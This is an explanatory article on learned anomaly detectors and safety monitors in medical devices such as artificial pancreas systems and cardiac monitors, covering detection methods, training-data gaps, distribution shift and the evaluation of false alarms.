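# Limits of learned anomaly detectors in medical devices: training data, sensor noise and adversarial attacks

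## How a learned anomaly detector works inside a medical device

A learned anomaly detector is software that learns from data what normal input looks like, or which patterns tend to come before harm, and flags new input that looks abnormal. Heart monitors use such models to detect irregular rhythms. Researchers have also built them for insulin pumps, surgical robots and operating tables, mostly as prototypes. In a device that acts on the body, the detector is usually part of a safety monitor, which checks sensor data and commands, and warns or intervenes when harm is likely. Many safety monitors use no learning and consist of a few hand-written rules.

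Learned anomaly detectors depend on their training data and on a clean sensor signal, and a person who can alter that signal may be able to defeat them. Following one device closely helps show where these well-known weaknesses come from.

### One pass through an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas, also called automated insulin delivery, doses insulin for people with diabetes. It connects a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a control algorithm and an insulin pump in a loop. The CGM is a worn sensor that estimates blood glucose, typically every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, so its readings lag behind blood glucose. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lag matters most after meals and during exercise.

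Each reading then goes to the control algorithm, or controller. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a controller as software that connects to a pump and a glucose monitor and automatically adjusts insulin delivery. Medtronic's SmartGuard controller runs inside the pump. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for SmartGuard, the continuous glucose monitor sends its reading to the pump over Bluetooth, the pump passes it to the algorithm, and the algorithm returns a delivery command.

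Controllers calculate that command in different ways. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller responds to how far glucose is from its target, the accumulated past error and how fast glucose is changing. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose and selects the dose that should keep the forecast near the target. Fuzzy-logic controllers encode clinicians' rules of thumb. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* that most systems forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead. However, a product comparison by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026) includes one that forecasts six hours ahead.

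*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor, tested in simulation, that sits between the controller and the pump. The monitor wraps around the controller and has access only to its inputs and outputs. It takes the glucose reading and the proposed dose, estimates how much earlier insulin is still active in the body (the "insulin on board"), and either passes the command to the pump or substitutes another.

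An insulin pump cannot take back a dose it has delivered. Rapid-acting insulin starts working after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. Because the insulin acts slowly, a monitor that catches a bad command early has time to correct it. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, about three hours passed on average between a controller fault and a hazardous glucose level.

If the monitor misses the bad command, the patient gets too much or too little insulin. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or death. Too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue and, in extreme cases, is also fatal.

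False alarms also cause harm, because a monitor that intervenes replaces a correct dose with a wrong one. The simulated monitors stopped insulin when they predicted low blood sugar and gave a fixed maximum dose when they predicted high blood sugar, so a mistaken prediction of high blood sugar could cause a dangerous low. A monitor built on a decision tree (a learned sequence of yes-or-no splits) prevented 40.3% of the hazards in these tests, but its false alarms created 227 new ones. A monitor that only sounds an alarm does less direct damage, but people who hear too many false alarms start to miss the real ones.

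### Faulty sensor, dangerous state or unsafe command

"Anomaly" covers at least three different problems in this loop. The sensor may be faulty, so its reading does not match the patient's glucose. The patient may be in a dangerous state that the sensor reports correctly. Or the controller may have issued an unsafe command. Whether a command is safe depends on context. For example, two units of insulin might suit a person whose glucose is 250 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and rising, but endanger the same person at 80 mg/dL and falling.

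A detector built for one of these problems may be useless for another. Zhou and colleagues look only for unsafe commands. They assume that the sensor data are sound or that something else protects them, such as a redundant sensor or a statistical test for sudden change. That assumption matters because the monitor and the controller share one sensor, so a wrong reading misleads both.

One reading can also fit all three descriptions. Suppose the CGM value drops from 110 to 58 mg/dL in ten minutes, just after the controller has ordered more insulin. The sensor may have come loose, or the patient's glucose may really be low, in which case the order was also unsafe. Stopping the insulin would protect the patient if glucose is low, but would let it climb if the sensor has slipped. An output of "abnormal" does not distinguish between these cases, and more specific outputs are harder to produce.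 When Zhou and colleagues retrained their learned monitors to classify the type of hazard as well as detect it, the rate of missed hazards rose by at least 14.3%.

### Fixed limits, z-scores and the Kalman filter

Anomaly detection in medical devices is older than machine learning. The simplest version is a fixed limit, such as an alarm when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose feature adds a forecast to the limit. According to the FDA summary, it suspends insulin for 30 minutes to two hours when sensor glucose falls below a preset threshold or the algorithm predicts that it will.

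A z-score measures how unusual a value is relative to past data:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the reading, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. *Hybrid Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Puder, Zink and colleagues, 2024) gives 2 to 3.5 as the usual range for the threshold. The method works best when the data follow a bell curve, which patient data rarely do. For other data, engineers can use the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data, and flag any reading more than 1.5 times that width below the first quartile or above the third.

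The Kalman filter brings in a model of how the system moves. It repeats two steps. In the prediction step, the model takes the last estimate and the last command and calculates what the next reading should be. In the correction step, the filter compares that prediction with the actual reading and shifts its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

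In this one-variable case, the gain K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger the more reliable the sensor is relative to the model. With a prediction of 130 mg/dL, a reading of 122 mg/dL and a K of 0.25, the new estimate is 128 mg/dL. The detector flags an anomaly when the gap between the reading and the prediction, here 8 mg/dL, exceeds a set threshold. The filter needs little computing power, and engineers can explain its output. The basic version assumes a linear system, while extended versions handle nonlinear ones with some drawbacks. All versions depend on an accurate model, which takes time and prior knowledge of the system to tune.

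People differ too much for one setting to work well for everyone. Two patients might both have an average glucose of 140 mg/dL, but with standard deviations of 30 and 50. A reading of 60 gives a z-score of −2.7 for the steadier patient and −1.6 for the other. With the threshold at 2.5, only the steadier patient gets an alarm, although 60 mg/dL is dangerously low for both.

Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they built a monitor from general medical guidelines: glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, should not change abruptly, and should return promptly from extremes. On one set of simulated patients, this monitor missed 32% of hazards and flagged 2% of harmless samples. On another set, it missed no hazards but flagged 99% of harmless samples, which made it useless for those patients. The two sets used different simulators and controllers, so differences between patients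 cannot explain the whole gap. A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of patient differences. It used one set of safety rules, with thresholds based on either the patient's own data or data pooled from other patients. For the three simulated patients whose results they report, the pooled thresholds missed 21% to 28% of hazards and the personal ones missed 0% to 2%, with false alarms below 1% for both.

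Later work on other equipment supports the same conclusion. Puder and colleagues studied an operating table that has to check whether its own position and load readings are plausible, and they later combined a Kalman filter with learned models for it. Such tables carry patients of up to about 250 kg, whose bodies deform as the table moves. They argue that a z-score limit loose enough to avoid false alarms across all those bodies would rarely catch a true error. Differences between patients also limit model-based methods. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues note that predictive controllers perform worse when the model does not match the individual's insulin sensitivity, meals or activity.

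### Five learned designs

A learned detector uses a description of "normal" fitted to data instead of one set by hand. Most designs reduce the input to a single number, the anomaly score, and flag the input when the score passes a threshold.

Prediction error is the method most similar to the Kalman filter. A model takes recent readings, say the last half hour, and forecasts the next one. The score is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual reading. If the forecast is 142 mg/dL and the sensor gives 118, the score is 24. The model is often a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next and can therefore use the order of the readings. To set the threshold, developers can run the model on its training data and take a high percentile of the errors, such as the 99th, which Puder and colleagues use. If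 99% of training errors were under 15 mg/dL, the detector flags a score of 24.

An autoencoder does no forecasting. It is a neural network in two halves: an encoder compresses a window of readings into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the window from them. So much information disappears in the middle that the network can rebuild only patterns like those common in its training data. The score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each original value xⱼ and its rebuilt version x̂ⱼ:

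L = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The detector flags an input as anomalous when L exceeds the threshold T. In an invented example, four readings taken five minutes apart are 120, 124, 129 and 133 mg/dL, and the autoencoder returns 121, 124, 128 and 134. The differences are −1, 0, 1 and −1, and L is the sum of their squares, 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. With T at 40, the detector doesn't flag the input. If the third reading is 90 instead, the autoencoder, which was trained mostly on smooth curves, returns 119, 122, 121 and 130. The differences are then 1, 2, −31 and 3, so L = 1 + 4 + 961 + 9 = 975, far above the threshold.

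A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal training data flags 1% of normal windows by construction. A CGM that produces a new window every five minutes produces 288 a day, so the detector would raise about three false flags a day even on data exactly like its training data. Some developers instead set the threshold at the largest error in training. This reduces false flags, but a single odd training example can push the threshold too high.

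One-class boundary methods represent each moment as a point defined by a few numbers, such as glucose, its rate of change and active insulin. An algorithm such as the one-class support vector machine fits a surface that encloses nearly all the training points, and the developer chooses in advance roughly what share may fall outside. The score is a point's distance outside the surface, with negative values inside, and the threshold is normally zero. These methods can detect dangerous combinations of values that are ordinary on their own. For example, a glucose of 90 mg/dL, a rapid fall and a large amount of active insulin are each ordinary, but a patient with all three at once may soon develop hypoglycemia.

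Isolation forests exploit the fact that unusual points are easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm cuts the data at random values, again and again, until each point stands alone, and it repeats this over many random trees. An outlier ends up alone after few cuts. With E(l) for the average number of cuts a point needs and c(n) for the average expected in a set of n points, the score is:

s = 2^(−E(l) / c(n))

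For 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2. A point that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies, and scores well below 0.5 indicate normal points. The method suits small processors because it needs little memory and no distance calculations. It can still do badly on raw signals. The isolation forest of Puder and colleagues flagged about 40% of normal data as anomalous when it was given only position readings from the simulated operating table.

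The hazard classifier is a different kind of detector because it learns from examples of harm. The LSTM version built by Zhou and colleagues takes 30 minutes of patient data and insulin commands and gives the probability that a hazard will follow. A probability above 0.5 means that "unsafe" is the more likely class. They labelled a training input as unsafe if a hazard occurred at any later time in the same simulation. Since researchers can't harm patients to collect such examples, the team injected 882 faults per virtual patient into simulated controllers. About 34% of the runs on one simulator and 39% on the other ended in a hazard. On the first simulator, the LSTM classifier missed 1% of hazards and flagged 4% of harmless samples.

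A detector that learns only from normal data flags anything unusual, including a harmless new exercise routine. A classifier can ignore harmless changes, but the only failures in its training data are those its developers thought to simulate.

### Recall, precision and the false alarm rate

Four counts define the usual measures of performance. The numbers below are invented and describe a detector that checks 10,000 CGM readings, or about five weeks of wear.

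| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True anomaly | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal input | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are true anomalies, here 90 of 288, or 31%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.46 here. *A systematic review of security and privacy issues* (Hameed, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) lists the same formulas for recall, precision and the false alarm rate, but its table also labels precision "specificity", which normally means the share of normal inputs left unflagged.

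The example shows why a low false alarm rate can mislead. The rate is only 2%, but more than two thirds of the flags are false because normal readings heavily outnumber anomalies. Accuracy is even more misleading, since this detector is right 97.9% of the time and one that never raised a flag would be right 99% of the time. Lowering the threshold usually raises both recall and the false alarm rate, so the two figures need to be read together.

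The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per sample or per simulation. On one simulator, the decision tree of Zhou and colleagues flagged 8% of harmless samples, but it raised a false alarm in 56% of the simulations without a hazard, each covering about 12 hours. The rate per simulation is more relevant to a patient trying to sleep through the night.

### What is on the market

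There is no exact count of marketed devices that contain a learned detector. The closest available figure comes from the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list, which the agency compiles mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and says is not comprehensive. MedTech Dive reported more than 1,400 authorized devices as of March 2026, most of them in radiology. By September the list had reached 1,614, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

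The detectors on the FDA list mostly monitor the heart. The Cardiologs platform, for example, uses a deep neural network to find arrhythmias in electrocardiograms (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). The list also includes DeepRhythmAI and VitalRhythm for heart rhythm, Abbott's implanted heart monitor Assert-IQ, Apple's hypertension notification and Empatica's seizure monitor EpiMonitor. These products look for a dangerous patient state and report it to a patient, carer or clinician, but they do not check commands sent to a pump.

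Some dose-advice software for diabetes, such as d-Nav, uses machine learning to predict insulin doses. Mitra and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that automated insulin delivery systems did not use machine learning, although they expected the predictive controllers in some of these systems to use it before long.

The published evidence still supported that statement in autumn 2026. In October, Galeano and colleagues sorted the commercial controllers into model predictive control (Omnipod 5, Control-IQ, CamAPS FX and DBLG1), PID control (MiniMed 780G) and fuzzy logic (MD-Logic), often with added rule-based safety limits. Neural-network controllers are still in trials. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot study in which one used a sixth of the computation of an established predictive controller and kept patients in the target range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the predictive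 controller.

The main doubt is whether algorithms described as "adaptive" use machine learning. MiniMed (2026) applies the word to the SmartGuard algorithm in a pump cleared in March, and according to the FDA summary, SmartGuard's algorithms "autonomously and continually adapt" to each person's insulin needs. Galeano and colleagues list "self-learning" among the features of some products. Adaptation can be modest. The MiniMed 780G recalculates its basal rate, the background supply of insulin, from a total daily dose that it updates at midnight, according to ADCES. Most engineers would call that updating a parameter, but there is no clear line between this and machine learning, and makers do not publish their full algorithms. The iLet system is the hardest to classify because it starts from body weight alone and adapts from there.

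None of these descriptions mentions a learned safety monitor either. The documented safeguards use rules and forecasts, for example to suspend insulin before a predicted glucose low or to leave automatic mode under set conditions. So the evidence on how learned monitors behave in an artificial pancreas comes from simulations and research prototypes, and none yet comes from patients using them at home.

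## Why training data must cover many patients and rare failures

A learned detector relies on training data to define what is normal or to provide examples of danger. It may flag a night-shift worker's meals if everyone in the data sleeps at night, and a hazard classifier may not recognise a blocked insulin tube if the data include no examples of one. Training data therefore need to cover normal variation, rare hazards and small groups, and to have reliable labels. Each of these needs has to be checked separately, because a dataset can meet one well and fail the others.

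### Four separate needs

Normal data must cover the differences between patients and the changes in each patient over time. *Data-Driven Blood Glucose Pattern Classification and Anomalies Detection* (Woldaregay, Årsand and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 47 studies and found that most relied on a theoretical threshold, which handles both kinds of variation poorly. It lists exercise and menstruation among the individual causes of glucose swings, and stress and infection among the unpredictable ones. A two-week recording may include no infection and only half a menstrual cycle. Newer learned models still have trouble with differences between patients, as a 2026 experiment described below found.

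Examples of hazards are harder to collect than normal data. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, built a detector for meals that artificial pancreas users forget to announce. The data came from a two-week study of 14 people. Twelve finished it, and only five had enough usable snacks eaten without a dose of insulin, with 7 to 18 snacks each and 55 in total. The team turned these into 1,555 images, about 28 per snack, but many images of one snack carry little information about other snacks. Pump failures are rarer than forgotten meals, so examples of them are probably even harder to collect.

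Someone also has to label the examples, and the model learns from any mistakes in the labels. Ngabonziza and colleagues took their "no meal" examples from the period between 2 and 4.5 hours after the same snacks, when glucose may still have been settling. Hospital records can also mislabel examples. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) points out that a clinician who responds to a warning may prevent the event, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm in the record.

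Finally, the data must cover small groups, all the relevant ages and each version of the device. Children's electrocardiograms (ECGs) differ from those of adults, so a model trained on adults may misread them. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 124,265 ECGs from 49,158 patients at a large US children's hospital. Only 1,117 of the recordings came from patients with tricuspid atresia, in which a heart valve fails to form. To imitate a smaller hospital, the team also trained on a random tenth of the data, which would contain about 112 recordings from these patients. If 2.7% of those showed a weakly pumping heart, as in the full training set, the model would have about three examples to learn from.

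### The chance of missing a group entirely

Suppose a condition affects 1 patient in 200 and changes how the body responds to insulin. If researchers recruit n patients at random, the chance that none of them has the condition is:

P(none) = (1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 0.995ⁿ

If a condition affects 1 in 200 patients, a random sample of 12 patients has a 94% chance of including no one with it, and a sample of 300 still has a 22% chance. Researchers would need 598 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one person with the condition.

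A detector can learn little about a rare characteristic from one patient. If 1 in 200 patients has the characteristic, a 300-patient dataset has a 56% chance of including no more than one of them, and a dataset needs 2,000 patients to include ten on average. Longer recordings do not help, because they add readings without adding patients. For example, 12 people who wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) for eight weeks produce up to 193,536 readings.

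Recruitment in real studies is also not random. The study behind the missed-meal detector accepted only adults who had used an insulin pump for more than three months and whose long-term blood sugar met a limit. A larger sample would still have excluded everyone else. The next section covers how many patients a developer needs for testing, which is a separate calculation from the number needed for training.

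### What the common datasets leave out

According to *Data-driven blood glucose level prediction in type 1 diabetes*, the public clinical dataset used most often in the glucose literature is OhioT1DM, which has 12 patients. Eight were between 40 and 60 years old, three were younger and one was older. *Deep learning for blood glucose level prediction* also uses a larger dataset, DCLP3, from a six-month trial of an automated insulin delivery system. For blood pressure and other vital signs, researchers often use intensive-care records such as MIMIC-III, the source for *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures*.

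| Data | Who is in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 12 adults with type 1 diabetes, eight weeks each | Children, nearly everyone over 60, other makers' pumps and sensors |
| DCLP3 | 112 people aged 14 to 71, six months each | Younger children, people without automated delivery, other devices |
| MIMIC-III | Intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, 2000 to 2014 | Other hospitals, newer equipment and practice, life at home |
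| Simulated patients | As many virtual patients as the simulator defines | Any event or illness outside its equations |

Even DCLP3 has a 57% chance of containing nobody with the 1-in-200 condition.

Researchers often narrow the data further. The MIMIC-III study kept only adults with complete vital signs and clinical records. It also removed patients from the low-blood-pressure group if they had received certain drugs, fluids or transfusions in the two hours before their first episode. The second exclusion makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves out patients whose clinicians had already started treatment, and a device in a real intensive-care unit would have to monitor such patients too.

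### Why hazards come from simulators

None of the three clinical datasets contains many dangerous device failures, so researchers create them in simulators, as Zhou and colleagues did. A simulator also records the true glucose value at every moment. Researchers can run the same simulated day with and without the fault to learn what the fault caused.

There is little direct evidence on how well the results carry over to people. The guideline-based monitor of Zhou and colleagues behaved very differently when the simulator and controller changed, and switching from simulated to real patients could matter as much or more. Virtual patients are also simpler than real ones. They usually share one set of equations and differ only in parameters such as insulin sensitivity.

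A failure in simulation is usually stronger evidence than a success, because virtual patients vary less than real ones. A detector that cannot handle virtual patients is unlikely to handle real ones, but one that succeeds may still fail when patients fall ill, have loose sensors or keep irregular habits.

### Eight controllers meet unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured a failure in learned controllers that were trained on one patient and then used on others. Anomaly detectors have the same problem. It is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

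The eight controllers used safe reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Each controller recommended insulin doses and meals to a virtual patient, who did not always comply. The researchers trained a separate version for each combination of three age groups and three treatment types: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. Each version trained on one virtual patient in one-day scenarios. The researchers then tested the controllers in seven-day simulations on nine patients not used in training.

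The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A second measure, the risk index, penalises both high and low glucose. Seven of the eight controllers followed the same pattern:

| Average for each of the seven controllers | Training patient | Unfamiliar patients | Limit set in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 82.8% to 89.4% | 74.1% to 77.7% | above 80% |
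| Risk index | 3.3 to 4.8 | 5.7 to 6.6 | below 5 |

Seven of the eight controllers met both limits on their training patient and missed both on the other patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. The eighth controller performed poorly even on its training patient, with 37% time in range, compared with 39% on the rest.

Kwon and colleagues trained the controller on one patient, a severe test, to represent a setting where patient data are scarce. Their experiment shows that a controller can meet a safety limit throughout training and miss it on the next patient, but it does not measure how quickly this gap would shrink with 10 or 100 training patients.

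The team then added a learned safety monitor, which they call a predictive shield. It takes the controller's top-rated doses, forecasts the patient's glucose after each one, and makes a dose less likely to be chosen if the forecast leaves a safe range. The forecasting model adapts to a new patient by combining several learned glucose curves, using weights fitted to that patient's data. This doesn't require retraining the controller.

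The shield raised time in range for type 1 patients by 3 to 8 points under six controllers and hardly changed it under the other two. The largest gain was 14 points, for type 2 patients with a pump. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield also raised time in range, but glucose swung more widely under three of the controllers. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse, because large corrections for high glucose caused lows, which then triggered extra food.

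Kwon and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for the shield, which blocks any dose forecast to take glucose below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If there is, for example, a 95% chance that the forecast overshoots true glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL, then an allowed dose keeps glucose at or above 70 with at least the same probability. The guarantee depends on how accurate the forecast is for each patient, and distribution shift can make it less accurate. In these tests, the forecasting model was trained on data from the same simulator that produced the test patients, so forecasting was easier than it would be with real people. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the model's forecasts.

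### The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index

Poorly chosen training examples can do as much harm as too few. The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), part of a commercial monitor from Edwards Lifesciences for patients in surgery and intensive care, warns when mean arterial pressure is likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. It uses logistic regression, a simple learned model, to turn 23 features of the blood pressure waveform into a score from 0 to 100, and an alarm sounds at 85.

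The paper that introduced the Hypotension Prediction Index reported an AUC of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argued in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* that the choice of examples had inflated this result.

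The developers took positive examples from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of low pressure, whatever the pressure was at that point. They took each negative example from the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. The data therefore contained no patient whose pressure stayed at 72 mmHg without an episode following. Every example below 75 mmHg came before an episode, so a model could classify those examples correctly from the current pressure, without forecasting anything. More patients would not have helped, because the selection rule would have excluded the same kind of case from a larger dataset.

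Enevoldsen and Vistisen found one validation study that avoided this selection. It reported an AUC of 0.77, though from only 77 episodes.

Later studies support much of the criticism. Michard and colleagues describe a study of 100 surgical patients in which the correlation between the index and current pressure was 0.99, and four studies in which the two predicted low pressure about equally well. They estimate that one third to two thirds of the index's alerts are false. They also suggest that an ordinary pressure alarm set at about 72 mmHg might work as well and cost less.

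The developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index argued that leaving out cases where blood pressure ended up between 65 and 75 mmHg was not an important limitation, and that false alarms in this "gray zone" might even be beneficial. Critics reply that such alarms can lead to overtreatment. One earlier study found an AUC of 0.93 for the index and 0.81 for current pressure, but Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not tell from its methods whether the comparison had the same bias. Longrois and de Tymowski (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is clinically relevant*, defend the index on physiological grounds and object to a "purely computational debate".

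*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compares the index with simple pressure alarms, using 448 episodes of low blood pressure in 91 surgical patients. The monitor shows a pop-up when the index stays at 85 or more for 40 seconds, and 55.6% of these pop-ups were correct. Pressure alarms set between 70 and 75 mmHg were correct only 20% to 32% of the time, but they went off without the 40-second wait. When the researchers added the same wait to the pressure alarms, the difference largely disappeared. Without the wait, only 30.6% of the index's alerts were correct.

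So most of the advantage seems to come from waiting 40 seconds, which requires no machine learning. The index may still help patients if it prompts staff to follow a treatment plan. Michard and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which using the index may have reduced low blood pressure, but also a trial of more than 900 patients that found no reduction in kidney injury, other complications or deaths.

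### A detector trained on a million recordings

Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI shows what a large, carefully labelled dataset can achieve on a narrow task. Implanted heart monitors record suspected episodes of atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and pauses in the heartbeat, and many of these alerts are false. AccuRhythm's neural networks run in the cloud, check each alert and hide those they classify as false. They cannot recover an episode that the implant missed.

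According to Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, the networks learned from more than a million ECGs labelled by a panel of experts. Two separate datasets served as the test:

| | Atrial fibrillation | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | 1,856 | 2,766 |
| Patients | 955 | 382 |
| False alerts removed | 88.2% | 97.4% |
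| True alerts lost | 0.8% | 0% |

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 atrial fibrillation alerts, of which 100 are true. At these rates, the filter would pass about 99 true alerts and 106 false ones. Precision would rise from 10% to 48%, but the clinic would miss about one true alert.

Results in routine use are harder to interpret. Katapadi and colleagues compared monitors with and without the filter in 19,320 US patients and found that those with the filter produced 58.5% fewer alerts that needed no action. But the two groups had different devices, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Medtronic paid the article's open-access fee, and two authors work for the company.

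In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) followed 445 patients in Scotland for a year before and a year after their hospitals switched on the filter. The number of alerts that staff reviewed fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter removed 1,007 alerts in the second year, or 29% of the 3,516 that staff would otherwise have seen. The remaining drop of 745 must have had other causes.

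The 29% is not directly comparable with the 88% and 97% in the tests, because it is a share of all alerts, true and false. The system also sends some alerts to staff automatically, such as those linked to symptoms or to atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour. Device version may also matter, because 438 of the 445 Scottish patients had the older Reveal LINQ implant, which did not yet have AccuRhythm when Katapadi and colleagues did their analysis.

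In the Scottish study, about 7% of the patients, or roughly 31 people, generated more than 90% of the alerts. Neither study of routine use counted the true episodes that the filter hid, so the loss rates of 0.8% and 0% come only from the original tests.

### What normal data cannot teach

Even unlimited normal data would leave a theoretical problem. Zhen Fang and colleagues published a proof in 2022 that, without assumptions about what anomalies look like, no method can learn to detect all of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a fuller version. "Out-of-distribution" inputs are those that come from a different source than the training data, and the theory measures a detector h by its overall risk:

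R(h) = (1 − π) × R_in(h) + π × R_out(h)

Here π is the share of inputs that are anomalous, R_in is the error rate on normal inputs and R_out is the error rate on anomalies. A problem is learnable if some method, trained only on normal data, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the data grow, whatever the anomalies are.

A simplified CGM example shows why this can fail. Suppose 10% of normal glucose traces are flat, as on a calm night, and half of the test traces are anomalous. One brand of sensor fails by getting stuck, which also produces a flat trace. Another brand fails by jumping wildly, which never happens in normal data. Both brands produce identical normal data. The developer can choose between two detectors:

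| Detector | Risk if sensors get stuck | Risk if sensors jump |
|---|---|---|
| Flags jumps and flat traces | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05 |
| Flags jumps only | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

The best detector depends on how the sensor fails, and normal data contain no information about that. The training data are the same for both brands, so any method must treat them the same way and will fall short of the best detector for at least one of them, even with a million more normal traces.

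The proof rules out only a method that works for every conceivable anomaly, and engineers rarely need one. If they know that a certain sensor tends to get stuck, they can add that knowledge as a rule, a physical model or a set of simulated faults. In one setting where normal and anomalous inputs never overlap, detection is provably learnable if the method can choose from a rich enough set of detectors. Medical signals often overlap, though. For example, a loose sensor and a patient in danger can both produce low readings.

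### How far the remedies go

Personal models deal most directly with differences between patients, and the personal thresholds of Zhou and colleagues missed far fewer simulated hazards than the pooled ones. The shield of Kwon and colleagues also adapts its forecasts to account for these differences. But a new patient has no history, so a device needs a general model for the first days or weeks. A personal model can also learn to classify an untreated problem as normal. It helps little with rare hazards such as pump failure, since most patients will have no past failure to learn from.

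Transfer learning reduces the amount of local data needed. Developers train a model on a large general dataset and then adapt it to a smaller one. *A Scoping Review of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an atrial fibrillation detector that started from a public ECG database, then selected the new recordings it was least certain about for experts to label. After 14 rounds it reached 100% recall and 95% precision, and the selection had cut labelling costs by more than 90%. However, a model can be confidently wrong about recordings of an unfamiliar condition, and selecting recordings by uncertainty alone would miss them.

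Some gains are possible without data from new patients. Yang and colleagues added small artificial distortions to the ECGs that their model found hardest to classify. They report competitive performance with 10% of the original data, particularly in some subgroups, such as patients with pacemakers.

Pretrained time-series models extend transfer learning. Developers train them on very large collections of signals, sometimes from many fields, so that they need little or no local data. In principle, such a model could describe ordinary variation well for a small hospital. It would still lack examples of any device fault missing from those collections, and the limit that Fang and colleagues proved also applies to it.

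Pooling data across hospitals is the most direct way to cover small groups. Ten hospitals with 300 patients each could together expect 15 patients with the 1-in-200 condition, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of having none. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing records. Federated learning avoids the need to share them by training the model inside each hospital and combining only the resulting updates. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) recommended it for building large and representative datasets in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*.

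A model trained on pooled data can also learn to rely on cues other than the disease itself. Petersen and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detector that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. If one hospital in a pool treats most of the severe cases, a model may learn to recognise that hospital's equipment instead of the disease. Developers can check for this by training without one hospital's data and then testing on it. Adding patients is not always best either. ROAST, an attack-resistant training method covered in a later section, raised recall by using fewer, selected patients.

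## How much testing it takes to show that misses and false alarms are rare

A developer with good training data still has to show that the detector rarely misses an anomaly or raises a false alarm. Both are harder to show because dangerous anomalies are rare. Most alarms will be false even at a low false alarm rate, and a test with few true anomalies gives little evidence of how often the detector misses them.

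### Why most flags are false

The base rate is the share of readings that are truly anomalous. Precision depends on it as much as on the detector:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 1 reading in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. In a million readings, it flags 99 of the 100 anomalies, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 normal readings. Its precision is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%. Perfect recall would hardly change the precision. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

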